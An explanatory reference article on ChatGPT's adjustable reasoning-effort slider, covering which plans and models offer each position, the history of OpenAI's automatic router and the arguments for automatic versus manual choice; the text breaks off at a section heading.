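# The ChatGPT thinking slider and adjustable reasoning effort

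## What is the ChatGPT thinking slider?

The thinking slider is a control in ChatGPT's message box that sets how much the underlying model reasons before it answers. Moving it higher makes replies slower but puts more intermediate work behind them. OpenAI released it to Plus and Pro subscribers on 6 August 2026, along with a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it controlled at launch. The slider sat behind a speedometer icon and had five positions from Instant to Pro, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI just made ChatGPT’s latest model more accessible to non-paying users* (2026), though not every plan includes all five. OpenAI has since extended it to GPT-6, from 7 October, and to GPT-6.2, which began to reach ordinary chats around 24 November, as Levytam reported in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (2026).

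The slider changes how much text the model generates for its own use while working toward an answer. All positions except Pro use the same model.

### Tokens, reasoning and effort

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text. A token is often a whole common word, but it can also be a fragment of a rarer word or a comma. English text averages about four tokens for every three words. To write, the model takes all the text so far, calculates how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Each new token requires another calculation through the whole network.

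Without reasoning, a model starts its answer with the first token it writes. That is fine for naming the capital of Peru but risky for anything with several steps. Suppose a user asks which of two phone contracts is cheaper over 30 months. One costs $30 a month throughout, and the other costs $20 a month for the first year and $38 after that. The second looks cheaper, and a model that has to choose in its opening words may well pick it. Developers train a reasoning model to work through the problem first, so it would write something like this before answering: 30 months at $30 is $900; 12 months at $20 is $240; 18 months at $38 is $684; $240 plus $684 is $924. The first contract is therefore cheaper by $24. Each of those figures is now part of the text from which the model calculates its next token, so later steps can build on earlier ones and the model has a chance to catch a mistake before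 it replies.

Reasoning tokens are the pieces of text that make up this working. They usually come before the visible answer, though some models also generate them between parts of it. Reasoning effort is the instruction about how much of this working to do. ChatGPT users set it with the slider, while programmers who use OpenAI's models through its API, the service for building them into other software, set it with a parameter. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists six values of that parameter for Sol: none, low, medium (the default), high, xhigh and max.

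More effort takes longer because the model generates tokens one after another. If it writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning, the user waits for 3,000 calculations before seeing the first word of the answer. Those calculations also occupy expensive hardware that could be serving someone else.

Reasoning adds to the price of an answer in the API, where OpenAI charges developers by the token and bills reasoning tokens as output. OpenAI lists Sol at $20 per million output tokens, so a 300-token answer costs 0.6 cents to generate. Adding 3,000 reasoning tokens raises the cost to 6.6 cents, eleven times as much, for an answer of the same length. (These token counts are invented; real ones vary a great deal with the question.) The developer Simon Willison had various models draw a pelican riding a bicycle at various effort settings, which produced a page of 18 drawings. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks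 GPT-5.6 model* (2026) reported that the price of the identical prompt depended on both the model and the effort.

ChatGPT subscribers pay a flat fee regardless of the effort level they choose. Axios explained that at higher effort, tasks take longer and users reach their plan's usage limits sooner.

### Plans, models and the three parts of ChatGPT

Access to the slider depends on the user's plan. ChatGPT has a Free plan and a plan called Go, which costs $8. Above these are Plus and Pro, and since 29 September 2026 Pro has had three tiers, at $100, $200 and $500 a month. Business and Enterprise are for organisations, whose administrators can decide which models staff may use. OpenAI's August announcement covered Plus and Pro but did not mention Business or Enterprise. Both organisational plans have thinking levels as of December 2026, according to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models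 in ChatGPT*, although some Enterprise customers may still see the older menu.

The GPT-5.6 family has three models, which OpenAI previewed in June 2026 and released on 9 July. According to Schenck in *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026), Sol is the largest, for demanding work such as coding or research into software vulnerabilities; Terra, the middle one, performs about as well as the earlier GPT-5.5; and Luna is the light model for people who care most about speed and cost. Axios reported that in July developers paid $6 per million output tokens for Luna, $15 for Terra and $30 for Sol. Sol's listed price has since fallen but is still well above Luna's July price.

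Model size and reasoning effort are separate choices, so a model of any size can answer immediately or reason at length. Extra reasoning lets a model make more use of what it learned in training, but it does not turn Luna into Sol. This distinction matters for what free users received in August.

The last distinction is between three parts of the product: Chat, Work and Codex. Chat is for ordinary conversation. Work, which OpenAI introduced on 9 July, is an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with limited supervision. It can research a subject, search connected apps and files, and produce a finished report or spreadsheet, while the user follows its progress and approves important actions. Codex is for software development. Since July, a desktop app has put all three in one window, but each has its own selection of models, and the usage allowances for Work and Codex are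 separate from those for Chat. OpenAI lists the following selection for the GPT-5.6 family.

| Part of ChatGPT | Used for | GPT-5.6 models on Free and Go | GPT-5.6 models on Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Questions and conversation | Luna | Sol |
| Work | Longer delegated tasks | None listed | Sol, Terra, Luna |
| Codex | Software development | Terra | Sol, Terra, Luna |

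Axios reported in July that Free and Go users could use Terra in both Work and Codex, but OpenAI's help page lists it for them only in Codex.

### The release of 6 August 2026

OpenAI staggered the release over about a week, following the timetable in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Plus and Pro users got the updated Sol and the slider on the first day, on web, mobile and desktop. Free and Go users were to get Luna as their default model later that week. The following week, they were to get unlimited text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse, and a Think button for harder questions. The button seems to have arrived on time, since OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list it as available on the web for both plans in an entry for 14 August.

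OpenAI tuned the updated Sol for everyday conversation and released it only in Chat. Work and Codex kept the earlier Sol, so from 6 August two different models had the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card (a report on safety and testing) published with the release, distinguishes them by month. The "August" versions of Sol and Luna run in Chat, and the "July" versions remain in Work and Codex. Anyone reporting a test of GPT-5.6 Sol therefore needs to specify which version they used.

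ChatGPT Work already had a thinking slider, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*. In August, OpenAI added the control to Chat, where people ask everyday questions.

The slider and the updated model came out together, so users can easily mistake the effects of one for those of the other. OpenAI illustrated the model update with a question about cycling across San Francisco after work, from the Mission to Ocean Beach, without getting soaked. The older model, GPT-5.5 Instant, replied that the rider would probably stay dry, then listed rain, wind and temperature in bullet points and added warnings about coastal mist, surf and rip currents. The updated model, Sol, answered that the rider should stay dry but that the headwind would matter more, and suggested a light wind layer. When the user added a departure time of 5:30, the older model produced a second list, while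 Sol adjusted its advice in a few sentences. OpenAI chose this example, so it is partly advertising, but it illustrates the new model's style. A Plus subscriber who noticed shorter, plainer answers that August may have been seeing the effect of the model update without having moved the slider.

Until August, quick replies in Chat came from GPT-5.5 Instant, and users who wanted deeper reasoning switched to a different model. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT with a smarter GPT-5.6 Sol and unlimited free chats* described the release as unifying the two experiences, with Sol behind both and the slider controlling how much thought goes into a response. OpenAI said that moving from Instant to a higher setting should feel as if the model is "taking extra time for a more comprehensive answer", not like switching to another model with its own tone or style.

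This is a reasonable goal. When the fast and slow answers come from different models, a user who asks for more thought also gets a different manner, and perhaps different habits about when to disagree or how much to explain. With one model behind both, the main difference is the amount of reasoning. But this was only OpenAI's aim, and the announcement included figures on factual errors but nothing on whether users experience the settings as one model.

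### What free users received

Free users did not get Sol or the slider. The confusion is understandable because OpenAI announced everything in one post, Sol and Luna are both called GPT-5.6, and a button labelled Think sounds like a thinking slider. Headlines about a "latest model" becoming more accessible to people who don't pay were accurate only if readers understood them to mean Luna.

The Think button is an on/off control. When a Free or Go user selects it, Luna still handles the request but spends longer on it. OpenAI states that Think does not use Sol, and that people who use ChatGPT without logging in cannot access Sol either.

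The Decoder reported the news under a headline saying OpenAI was restricting free users to its weakest model. OpenAI said this was inaccurate because Luna was better than GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous free default. The Decoder accepted the correction and amended its text, but stood by its main complaint that free users had lost all access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models, and that many of them don't realise it because they assume ChatGPT is the same product for everyone.

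Both sides can be right. Luna was better than the model it replaced, and OpenAI's own tests of factual accuracy support that. It was also the smallest model in its family, and no button on the free plan switched users to a larger one. This makes it hard to compare results across plans. A Free user who selected Think that August and a Plus subscriber who set the slider to High had both asked for more reasoning, but from models of different sizes. If the subscriber got the better answer, the extra reasoning may have had little to do with it.

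## What does each slider position do, and who can use it?

On the web, subscribers set the thinking level from the message box in Chat. Opening the control there shows the slider, with the current position, such as High, written above it next to a small arrow. Selecting that label opens the list of models on the subscriber's plan. OpenAI instructs users on its help page to pick the model first and then the thinking level. The order matters because the available levels can change with the model.

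OpenAI also announced the slider for mobile and desktop, but its written instructions cover only the web. A short animation from Android Authority shows the user selecting the speedometer icon in the app's toolbar and dragging to a position. The desktop app requires an extra step because it also contains Work and Codex. According to OpenAI's release notes, a switcher in that app has separated ChatGPT from Codex since July, and within ChatGPT the user chooses between Chat and Work. Work has its own levels, and the presets OpenAI mentioned in October included GPT-6.1 Sol at Light and GPT-6.1 Terra at Medium. Chat has no Light position and offers neither model, so advice about Work settings doesn't apply to it.

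ChatGPT keeps a subscriber's chosen effort level for more than one message. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to Chat in October, it moved subscribers who had selected Latest, the menu entry for the newest model, to GPT-6 "at the same effort", which it could do only if ChatGPT had stored their effort level. OpenAI also says that selecting GPT-5.6 Sol keeps the conversation on that model and its thinking levels. It is unclear from these statements whether a new conversation starts at the level of the last one, or whether a choice made on a phone also applies on the web. Subscribers who care about the level can check the label before they send a question.

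### The five positions

OpenAI describes Instant as being for fast responses to everyday questions, Medium as "standard thinking", and High as "extended thinking". Extra High is the highest level available with GPT-6 Sol. Pro uses a different model and is for difficult tasks and longer-running work. The help page doesn't list a number of seconds or reasoning tokens for any position, so subscribers can tell from the names that High involves more reasoning than Medium, but not how much more.

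In its August announcement, OpenAI suggested a low setting for everyday questions and a higher one for planning, research, writing, coding, or decisions that need more thought. These tasks cover a large share of what people do with ChatGPT, and the advice doesn't help users choose between Medium and High.

Each plan includes the following positions as of December 2026.

| Plan | Instant | Medium and High | Extra High | Pro |
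|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | Yes, with Luna | No (Think button instead) | No | No |
| Plus | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Business | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enterprise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Administrators in Business and Enterprise can restrict the models, so an employee may see fewer options than the table suggests.

Plus subscribers have three of the slider's five positions, which is easy to miss in the launch coverage. Android Authority showed all five in an animation, and its article said the slider was available to Plus and Pro users without distinguishing between them. Plus did not include Extra High that week. KNTS's *ChatGPT gets a GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning slider as Luna expands free chats* did note that Extra High was only for higher-tier plans.

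Pro is the name of both a subscription plan and a slider position, and a Business user can use the position without having the plan. The word also appears in the names of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and GPT-6 Pro.

At launch, the Pro position ran on GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. It now normally runs on GPT-6 Pro, which is based on GPT-6 Astra, a model for complex, multi-step work that OpenAI introduced on 3 September. Since 16 October, GPT-6 Pro has also been able to run several agents in parallel on parts of a task. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro is still available to users who select GPT-5.6 Sol in the model list and then choose Pro. Plus subscribers cannot use either Pro model in Chat, but their plan includes GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex.

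Moving from Extra High to Pro also removes what OpenAI calls Intelligent UI, which arrived in Chat with GPT-6. This feature lets an answer combine text with diagrams, side-by-side comparisons or working tools such as a mortgage calculator, and it is available from Instant to Extra High.

Pro has become harder to find since the latest update. GPT-6.2 covers Instant to Extra High but has no Pro version. A user with access to Pro has to open the model list, choose Latest and then select 6 Pro, which doesn't appear while GPT-6.2 is selected. In the older menu, the path is GPT-6 and then Pro. Even a Pro subscriber may therefore no longer see the familiar slider with five positions.

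### The models behind the slider

Launch reports disagreed about which model answered at Instant. KNTS wrote that Instant still ran on GPT-5.5 Instant, that Sol handled only Medium and above, and that ChatGPT could move a question from Instant to Medium by itself. OpenAI's announcement contradicts the first claim by describing a single model for both quick replies and longer reasoning on Plus and Pro, and 9to5Mac reported the same.

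OpenAI's version is more trustworthy. The company runs the service, and it advertised a consistent tone across the levels as one of the main benefits, which would make little sense if the lowest level used an older model. KNTS probably took its description of Instant from an outdated OpenAI help page. Its article cites a passage on that page about limits on free access to GPT-5.5 Instant, a model OpenAI was replacing for free users that week, and OpenAI had probably not finished updating the page.

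Starting on 6 August, GPT-5.6 Sol therefore powered every position from Instant to Extra High. OpenAI has since added two newer models to Chat.

| Start of rollout | Instant to Extra High | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro |
| 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Pro |
| 23 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | GPT-6 Pro |

The dates in the table apply only to the lower four positions, since Pro changed on a different schedule. OpenAI's release note of 7 October describes Pro as continuing to use GPT-6 Astra, so Pro must have switched to Astra within five weeks of that model's introduction. The menu lists GPT-6 Sol as GPT-6, which can confuse anyone searching for it by its full name.

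GPT-6.2 reached Work and Codex first. According to OpenAI's help page on 21 November, Chat still had its existing models. Schock (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT*, citing the German outlet heise online, that the rollout in Chat began on Monday 23 November. Levytam's report was published a few minutes after midnight UTC on the Tuesday, when it was still Monday in the United States, so it fits that date. Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users get GPT-6.2, but Free and Go users do not for now. As in August, OpenAI tuned a separate version for conversation, so GPT-6.2 in Chat isn't quite the same model as GPT-6.2 Sol in Work.

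The rollout was still under way in early December, so two Plus subscribers who selected High on the same day could get different models, one GPT-6.2 and the other GPT-6 Sol.

The same problem can affect a single subscriber over time. Someone who selected Latest and High in August and never changed the settings could have received answers from three different models by December. If the answers got better or worse, the thinking level can't be the reason, since it stayed the same. Selecting GPT-5.6 Sol by name avoids this, because OpenAI doesn't change that selection when a newer model arrives.

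The option to choose GPT-5.6 Sol may soon disappear. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.2 Sol登陆ChatGPT，GPT-5.6系列将于12月23日退役* (2026), a Chinese news report of 24 November, gives 23 December as the retirement date for the GPT-5.6 series. According to OpenAI's help page in early December, GPT-5.6 Sol is still a separate choice and the GPT-6 rollout does not retire older models. Both can be true, since OpenAI could retire GPT-5.6 separately. Anyone who relies on a fixed GPT-5.6 setting, for instance to compare levels over several weeks, may lose it after that date.

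### What does not move the setting

On Plus and Pro, typing "think harder" or "think deeply" in a message does not change the thinking level, according to the October 2026 version of OpenAI's help page. A difficult question doesn't change it either. If a subscriber pastes a complicated tax problem into a chat set to Instant, the model answers at Instant, whereas earlier versions of ChatGPT might have switched to longer reasoning automatically.

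The words still reach the model as part of the message, so they may well change the answer, perhaps by making it longer or more cautious. But the subscriber has to use the control to get a higher level.

ChatGPT can depart from the user's selection in some cases. OpenAI wrote in October that ChatGPT could still switch automatically for safety, but did not explain on that page what triggers a switch or which model then answers. ChatGPT may also continue with another model when a user reaches a limit. Business workspaces have a setting called Higher intelligence, under Settings > General, which controls whether ChatGPT adds thinking automatically while Instant is selected. Two colleagues on different plans can therefore ask the same question with Instant selected and get different amounts of reasoning.

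OpenAI had removed the passage about "think harder" from the help page by 21 November and had not restored it in the December version. The deletion is weak evidence that anything changed, since OpenAI revised other parts of the page in the same weeks. In the December version, OpenAI still tells Plus and Pro users on the web to choose the amount of thinking themselves and says they do not have the Higher intelligence setting. The October rule probably still applies, but it is no longer OpenAI's current wording.

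### Voice

On 9 September, OpenAI extended text chat's controls for model and reasoning effort to ChatGPT Voice, which runs on GPT-Live, a family of models that can listen and speak at the same time. The controls replaced Voice's own intelligence levels, called Instant, Medium and High. The choices available depend on the user's plan.

The setting works a little differently in Voice, because GPT-Live still handles the conversation. Voice brings in GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra when it needs to search or reason through a harder question, and the chosen effort presumably applies to that part. At High, a chat about the weekend may seem no different from Instant, while a request to compare three pension schemes should take longer. OpenAI's September note named only those two models, but it was published before GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.2 arrived in Chat.

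### The Think button and the model behind it

OpenAI's announcement showed the Think button, the on/off control on Free and Go, with a dialog headed "Get smarter answers". The dialog offered a choice between upgrading to Plus and turning on deeper reasoning. OpenAI does not say on its help page whether Think corresponds to Medium, High or something else on the paid slider.

Paid users can't select Luna or Terra in Chat either. This rules out the most obvious test of what a subscription adds: running Luna on both plans with the same amount of reasoning. The Decoder found the difference in quality between the plans "hard to miss" in its testing, but its brief remark doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the extra thinking.

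OpenAI's documents are inconsistent about which Luna model free users now get. According to its help page, GPT-5.6 Luna is both the default for Free and Go and the model behind Think. According to its 7 October release notes, GPT-6 Luna would start rolling out to those two plans the next day.

Press coverage supports the release notes. Moon (2026), in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*, reported the wider rollout on 8 October, and Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT can now give you interactive answers* said free users were getting the feature that day. Interactive answers arrived with GPT-6, so if free users received them as described, they were very unlikely to have stayed entirely on the older model.

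Some of the help page's text is clearly left over from the summer, such as the statement that GPT-5.6 Luna "is becoming" the default, months after the August release. But OpenAI also names GPT-5.6 Luna in passages about the move to GPT-6, which it must have written in October or later and kept when it revised the page in November and December. These passages make the page harder to dismiss as outdated. OpenAI may have repeated an old fact in new text, or the older Luna may still handle some free traffic.

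GPT-6 Luna has probably been the default for ordinary free chats since 8 October. The evidence that Think also uses it is weaker, because the release note doesn't mention the button and the help page explicitly lists its model as GPT-5.6 Luna. It would be unusual for a button meant for harder questions to use an older model, but these OpenAI documents don't rule it out. Anyone testing Think in December 2026 should record the date and describe the model as Luna, without a version number.

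## Why does ChatGPT let users choose instead of deciding for them?

OpenAI first let ChatGPT decide whether a question needed longer reasoning, starting in August 2025. It withdrew this automatic switching from Free and Go users in December 2025 and from Plus and Pro subscribers on 14 September 2026. The publicly known reasons have more to do with waiting times and cost than with evidence that people choose well. The few public figures suggest that most people don't choose.

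### The GPT-5 router

Before GPT-5, subscribers picked from a menu of models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They had to know that o3 and o4-mini reasoned before answering and that the other two did not. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 partly to end this guesswork. SemiAnalysis' *GPT-5 Ad Monetization and the SuperApp* quoted OpenAI's launch description of GPT-5 as one system with a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router between them. The router was software that examined each message and picked a model. Paying users could also select the reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, from a menu.

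A router has to choose a model before any reasoning has happened, which makes the choice difficult. The question about two phone contracts at the start of this reference is short and plainly worded, but the obvious answer is wrong, and you have to do the sums to find that out. If the router sends that question to the fast model, the user may get a wrong answer stated confidently. If it sends every question to the reasoning model to be safe, users have to wait longer for answers to simple questions, such as what the capital of Peru is.

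GPT-5's launch went badly. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* listed a malfunctioning switcher, misleading performance graphs and the sudden loss of older models among its problems. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, blamed the router for the anger, though the headline added that routing might still be the future of AI. Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) pointed to the removal of models people had grown attached to. The router was introduced and the older models were removed in the same week, so the backlash is poor evidence about routing alone.

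On 12 August, five days after the launch, OpenAI added a choice between Auto, Fast and Thinking and brought GPT-4o back for paying users. In the release note, OpenAI still expected most people to want Auto. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* said that complexity "can't be eliminated, only shifted", and that users now had to make up for the router's failures.

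### From three modes to a slider

On 17 September 2025, OpenAI added a toggle for how long GPT-5 Thinking worked on a question, because some users had complained about the wait. Plus and Business subscribers could choose Standard or Extended, and Pro subscribers could also choose Light or Heavy. The default on Plus changed from Extended to the faster Standard setting, so Plus subscribers who didn't use the toggle got less reasoning than before.

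The larger change came on 11 December 2025, with GPT-5.2. OpenAI announced that it was removing automatic switching for Free and Go users to "maximize choice". They would get GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from the tools menu. The stated reason is odd because these users apparently gained no new choice when they lost the automatic upgrade. OpenAI wrote that they could "still" select Thinking, which implies that they already had the option.

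According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which drew on reporting by WIRED, a person familiar with the matter said the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day because reasoning models could take minutes to answer a complex question. The Decoder added that sending more questions to expensive models cost OpenAI money. OpenAI told WIRED that Free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back for free users once the technology had improved.

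These accounts are compatible, since people who give up on ChatGPT because it takes too long also prefer the standard chat experience. The claim about daily users comes from one anonymous source, but OpenAI's explanation lends it some support. Neither account indicates that free users had started picking the right model for themselves.

The Decoder also listed the loss of a safety feature, because the router had sent messages from people in distress to models better suited to them. This loss was probably smaller than it sounds. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 3 October 2025, GPT-5 Instant had caught up with GPT-5 Thinking on such conversations and OpenAI was already sending them to Instant, so by December a distressed free user would have reached a fast model with or without the router.

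OpenAI removed the router from the Free and Go plans in December and began testing advertisements on those plans on 9 February 2026, so the tests did not depend on a system that moved free users to a reasoning model. This counts against one theory about the router's purpose. SemiAnalysis had argued that OpenAI was preparing to make money from its free users and that "it all begins with the router", which was plausible because software that sorts questions by difficulty could also learn to recognise questions about buying something.

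Paying users kept automatic switching, though OpenAI made it less prominent. The picker of 17 March 2026 offered Instant, Thinking and Pro, with automatic switching in a separate Configure menu. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just made it easier to pick the right model* compared the new picker to the one in Google's Gemini and reported that automatic selection was on by default. OpenAI had said only that it was on for users whose last chat had used Auto. In April, OpenAI moved the picker into the message box on the web and put the effort settings inside it.

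On 10 June 2026, OpenAI renamed the settings from Standard, Extended and Heavy to Medium, High and Extra High, about two months before the slider appeared in Chat. That same month, paying users on iOS and Android became able to change the model for a single message by holding down the send button, without changing their usual choice.

OpenAI dropped the Light setting in the June update. TheWinCentral, a small technology news site, wrote that less than 1% of paid subscribers had reportedly used it. Light may well have been unpopular, but the percentage doesn't show that, or that few people want fine control, because it is a share of all paid subscribers and only Pro subscribers could select Light. If Pro made up 3% of paid subscribers (an invented figure), a quarter of Pro subscribers could have used Light every day and the total would still have been less than 1%.

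The slider then appeared in Work and, on 6 August, in Chat. iGeeksBlog's *ChatGPT gets a GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning slider as Luna expands free chats* reported that ChatGPT could still move a question from Instant to Medium automatically. For 39 days, a Plus subscriber who set the slider to Instant could get Medium instead, unless they had turned automatic switching off in the settings.

On 14 September, OpenAI ended this for Plus and Pro users worldwide and removed the Higher intelligence setting from the web version of those plans. It gave no reason. It may have found the feature unnecessary, because the same model now answered at both levels. Switching to Medium only added reasoning, which subscribers could do themselves by moving the slider. OpenAI may also have wanted to save computation. The release note is consistent with either explanation.

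The table below shows when ChatGPT could move an ordinary question to longer reasoning by itself.

| Period | Free and Go | Plus and Pro | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| December 2025 to September 2026 | No | Yes, unless turned off | Yes, unless turned off |
| Since 14 September 2026 | No | No, except for safety | Yes, unless turned off |

ChatGPT still makes some choices automatically, including when to do less work on a question. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced Fast answers, which replies more quickly to common factual questions, such as a request to see the Seven Wonders of the World, when ChatGPT has a high-confidence answer ready. These replies don't use the user's past chats or memory, and users can turn the feature off under Personalization.

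### The case for automatic choice

The best evidence for automatic choice comes from figures that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted on 10 August 2025, three days after GPT-5's release. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from less than 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus users had risen from 7% to 24% (quoted in Willison, 2025).

In the earlier figures, 93% of Plus subscribers used no reasoning models on a typical day, even though their $20-a-month plan included them. Fast Company concluded that large numbers of people weren't using AI to its fullest extent.

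But we can't tell from a daily share how many people never used a reasoning model. If every Plus subscriber had used ChatGPT daily and switched to a reasoning model once a fortnight, when a question needed it, the daily figure would also have been about 7%. The low figure would then reflect sensible use rather than ignorance. That explanation is hard to believe for the free plan, where the figure was below 1%, but Altman's numbers don't rule it out for Plus.

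The increase is also hard to interpret. Altman didn't separate questions that the router sent to the reasoning model from those where users selected it by hand, and many people must have been trying out the new model that weekend. The period also included the days when the switcher malfunctioned. The router was probably responsible for much of the rise, particularly among free users, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

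Altman drew a different conclusion from the same figures. Dataconomy reported that he expected the use of reasoning to "greatly increase" and gave this as a reason to raise usage limits. Four months later OpenAI removed the feature that had presumably driven the growth on the free plan. The number of users helps to explain why. OpenAI reported more than 700 million a week in September 2025, so an extra six percentage points among free users plausibly meant that tens of millions more people a day were using the costlier model without paying for it.

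None of these numbers show whether the extra reasoning improved anyone's answers. OpenAI's release notes contain no error rate for the router, and the number of people who used a reasoning model doesn't show whether they needed one.

Whether a router helps depends mostly on what its users would otherwise do. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT 100 questions, of which 10 need long reasoning. The table uses invented numbers to compare four ways of handling all 100.

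| Who decides | Hard questions answered without long reasoning | Easy questions that wait for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A user who always leaves the slider at Instant | 10 | 0 |
| A router that catches 7 hard questions and misjudges 9 easy ones | 3 | 9 |
| An attentive user who catches 9 hard questions and misjudges 5 easy ones | 1 | 5 |
| A user who always leaves the slider at High | 0 | 90 |

This router is mediocre, and the attentive user does better on both counts, but it is still a large improvement for anyone who would have stayed at Instant. The case for automatic choice therefore depends on how many people would stay there, like the user in the first row. Altman's figures suggest that most would, at least on the free plan.

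In its article on the December rollback, The Decoder pointed out that most people don't know ChatGPT contains different models, and that many who do can't tell which one suits a question. It said OpenAI should teach people that slower answers are often better, rather than give in to their impatience.

When the slider arrived in August 2026, The Decoder doubted it would help. It argued that users had largely ignored the old model switcher, and that choosing the right model had probably mattered far more than choosing among five reasoning levels would. It also argued that adding more controls doesn't make the experience better.

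The first half of that argument is well supported, at least for 2025. The second half is weaker because the slider is much easier to understand than the old switcher. People had to know what o3 was to use the switcher, but now they only have to know whether they want a quick answer or a careful one. They may still ignore the slider, but their neglect of a list of obscure names isn't strong evidence that they will. OpenAI has not published figures on how often subscribers move the slider, and those would be more informative than anything from 2025.

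### The case for manual choice

A router works from what the user has typed, but the user often knows something important that they didn't type. For example, one person might ask "How much notice do I have to give under this contract?" out of curiosity, while another plans to resign that afternoon and could lose a month's pay if the answer is wrong. If the wording and the contract are identical, even an excellent router has no grounds for treating the two requests differently, but the person about to resign can set the slider to High.

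Someone who needs a rough figure before a meeting may also prefer a fast answer to a better one, even on a hard question. By December 2025 ChatGPT had an "Answer now" button that let users cut the reasoning short once it had started. The Decoder advised anyone who cared about quality never to press it, which is too strict for someone who has only two minutes. Waiting has been less of a problem since October 2026, because GPT-6 can begin its answer while it is still thinking.

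Few subscribers can have known that automatic switching also left them without Thinking's larger context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. According to OpenAI's June 2026 help page *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, Instant had a context window of 32,000 tokens on Plus, while Thinking had one of 256,000, half of it for input. The page specified that the larger window applied only when the user selected Thinking by hand.

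With GPT-5.5, a subscriber who selected Thinking had room for a whole conversation of 50,000 words, or about 67,000 tokens. A subscriber who left Instant selected and relied on the switch to longer reasoning did not get the larger context window, so ChatGPT could have reasoned at length without the beginning of the conversation. These figures may not apply to the current models.

Users also couldn't always tell whether ChatGPT had switched from Instant to Thinking. If a subscriber selected Thinking, ChatGPT showed a trace of its reasoning, however brief. But OpenAI warned that if Instant had passed the question on, ChatGPT might not show a trace when the reasoning was brief. Two similar questions could therefore get different amounts of reasoning, with nothing on screen to explain why one answer was better.

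In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Model selection not being honored*, a user who was apparently a Plus subscriber using GPT-5.2 complained of selecting Thinking and getting instant replies with mistakes in them. They said that when they pointed out a mistake, ChatGPT reasoned for around ten seconds and gave a good answer, then went back to instant replies. The user suspected OpenAI of secretly routing Thinking requests to the fast model to save money.

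This is one person's experience, and it has a more innocent explanation. Since GPT-5.1, in November 2025, OpenAI had been training its Thinking model to spend less time on questions that looked easy, so the model the writer selected may have stopped early. If so, the complaint also applies to manual controls. Moving the slider to High narrows the range of outcomes but doesn't guarantee long reasoning, because the model still adjusts the amount to the question and can misjudge a question just as a router can.

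The arguments for manual choice justify giving people a control better than they justify removing automatic switching. Between March and September 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers could choose a level by hand and could turn automatic switching off, so anyone who knew how much a question mattered could already set the level to match. When OpenAI removed automatic switching, subscribers who set the level themselves gained little beyond a clearer meaning for Instant, while those who never touch the slider lost the occasional longer answer.

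That clearer meaning has some value. Instant used to be unpredictable for people who didn't know about the option in the settings menu. Now a Plus subscriber who gets a poor answer at Instant at least knows what to try next. For those who would try it, this makes up for losing automatic switching. For the rest, automatic switching was probably better, provided that the router worked reasonably well. OpenAI has published nothing showing whether it did.

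### Why Business still has both

Business subscribers still have both the slider and automatic reasoning at the Instant level. The Higher intelligence setting controls this automatic reasoning, which may occasionally make Instant slower to respond. An employee who turns the setting off gets roughly what a Plus subscriber has, a level that changes only when the user changes it.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* warns that automatic reasoning may use up an employee's reasoning allowance even when Instant is selected. In June 2026, by contrast, when Plus subscribers still had the feature, OpenAI did not count automatic switches toward their limit for manual Thinking. If a Business user seems to be running out of reasoning without ever having chosen it, the automatic setting is the first thing to check.

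OpenAI hasn't explained why Business kept the feature when Plus and Pro lost it. Many employees use ChatGPT because their employer bought it, and they may be even less inclined than individual subscribers to learn what the levels mean, so automatic help makes sense for them. OpenAI may also have a commercial reason, since Business workspaces can buy credits to continue eligible usage beyond their included limits. If those credits cover reasoning in Chat, extra thinking can bring in revenue on a Business account, while it only adds to OpenAI's costs on a flat-fee Plus account.

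In larger organisations, an administrator can make the decision. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, administrators may have controls for automatic routing under Workspace settings > Models, though the names and options vary between workspaces. Employees can still pick any reasoning level their workspace allows. Administrators have also been able to use routing to limit costs. In March 2026, OpenAI let Enterprise customers send automatic requests to GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, by default. An employee whose question triggered longer reasoning then got it from a weaker model, much as a free user does now with the Think button.

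## How can one model reason for longer or shorter on request?

A model writes its reasoning one token at a time, then produces a special token that separates the reasoning from the answer. The length of the reasoning depends on how soon that token becomes likely. Developers can therefore get both short and long reasoning from the same model by training it to take account of an instruction about effort.

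OpenAI documents this instruction for developers but has not published how it trained GPT-5.6 Sol to follow it. The best explanations come from two models OpenAI released for anyone to download and from other groups' research.

### From the slider to the answer

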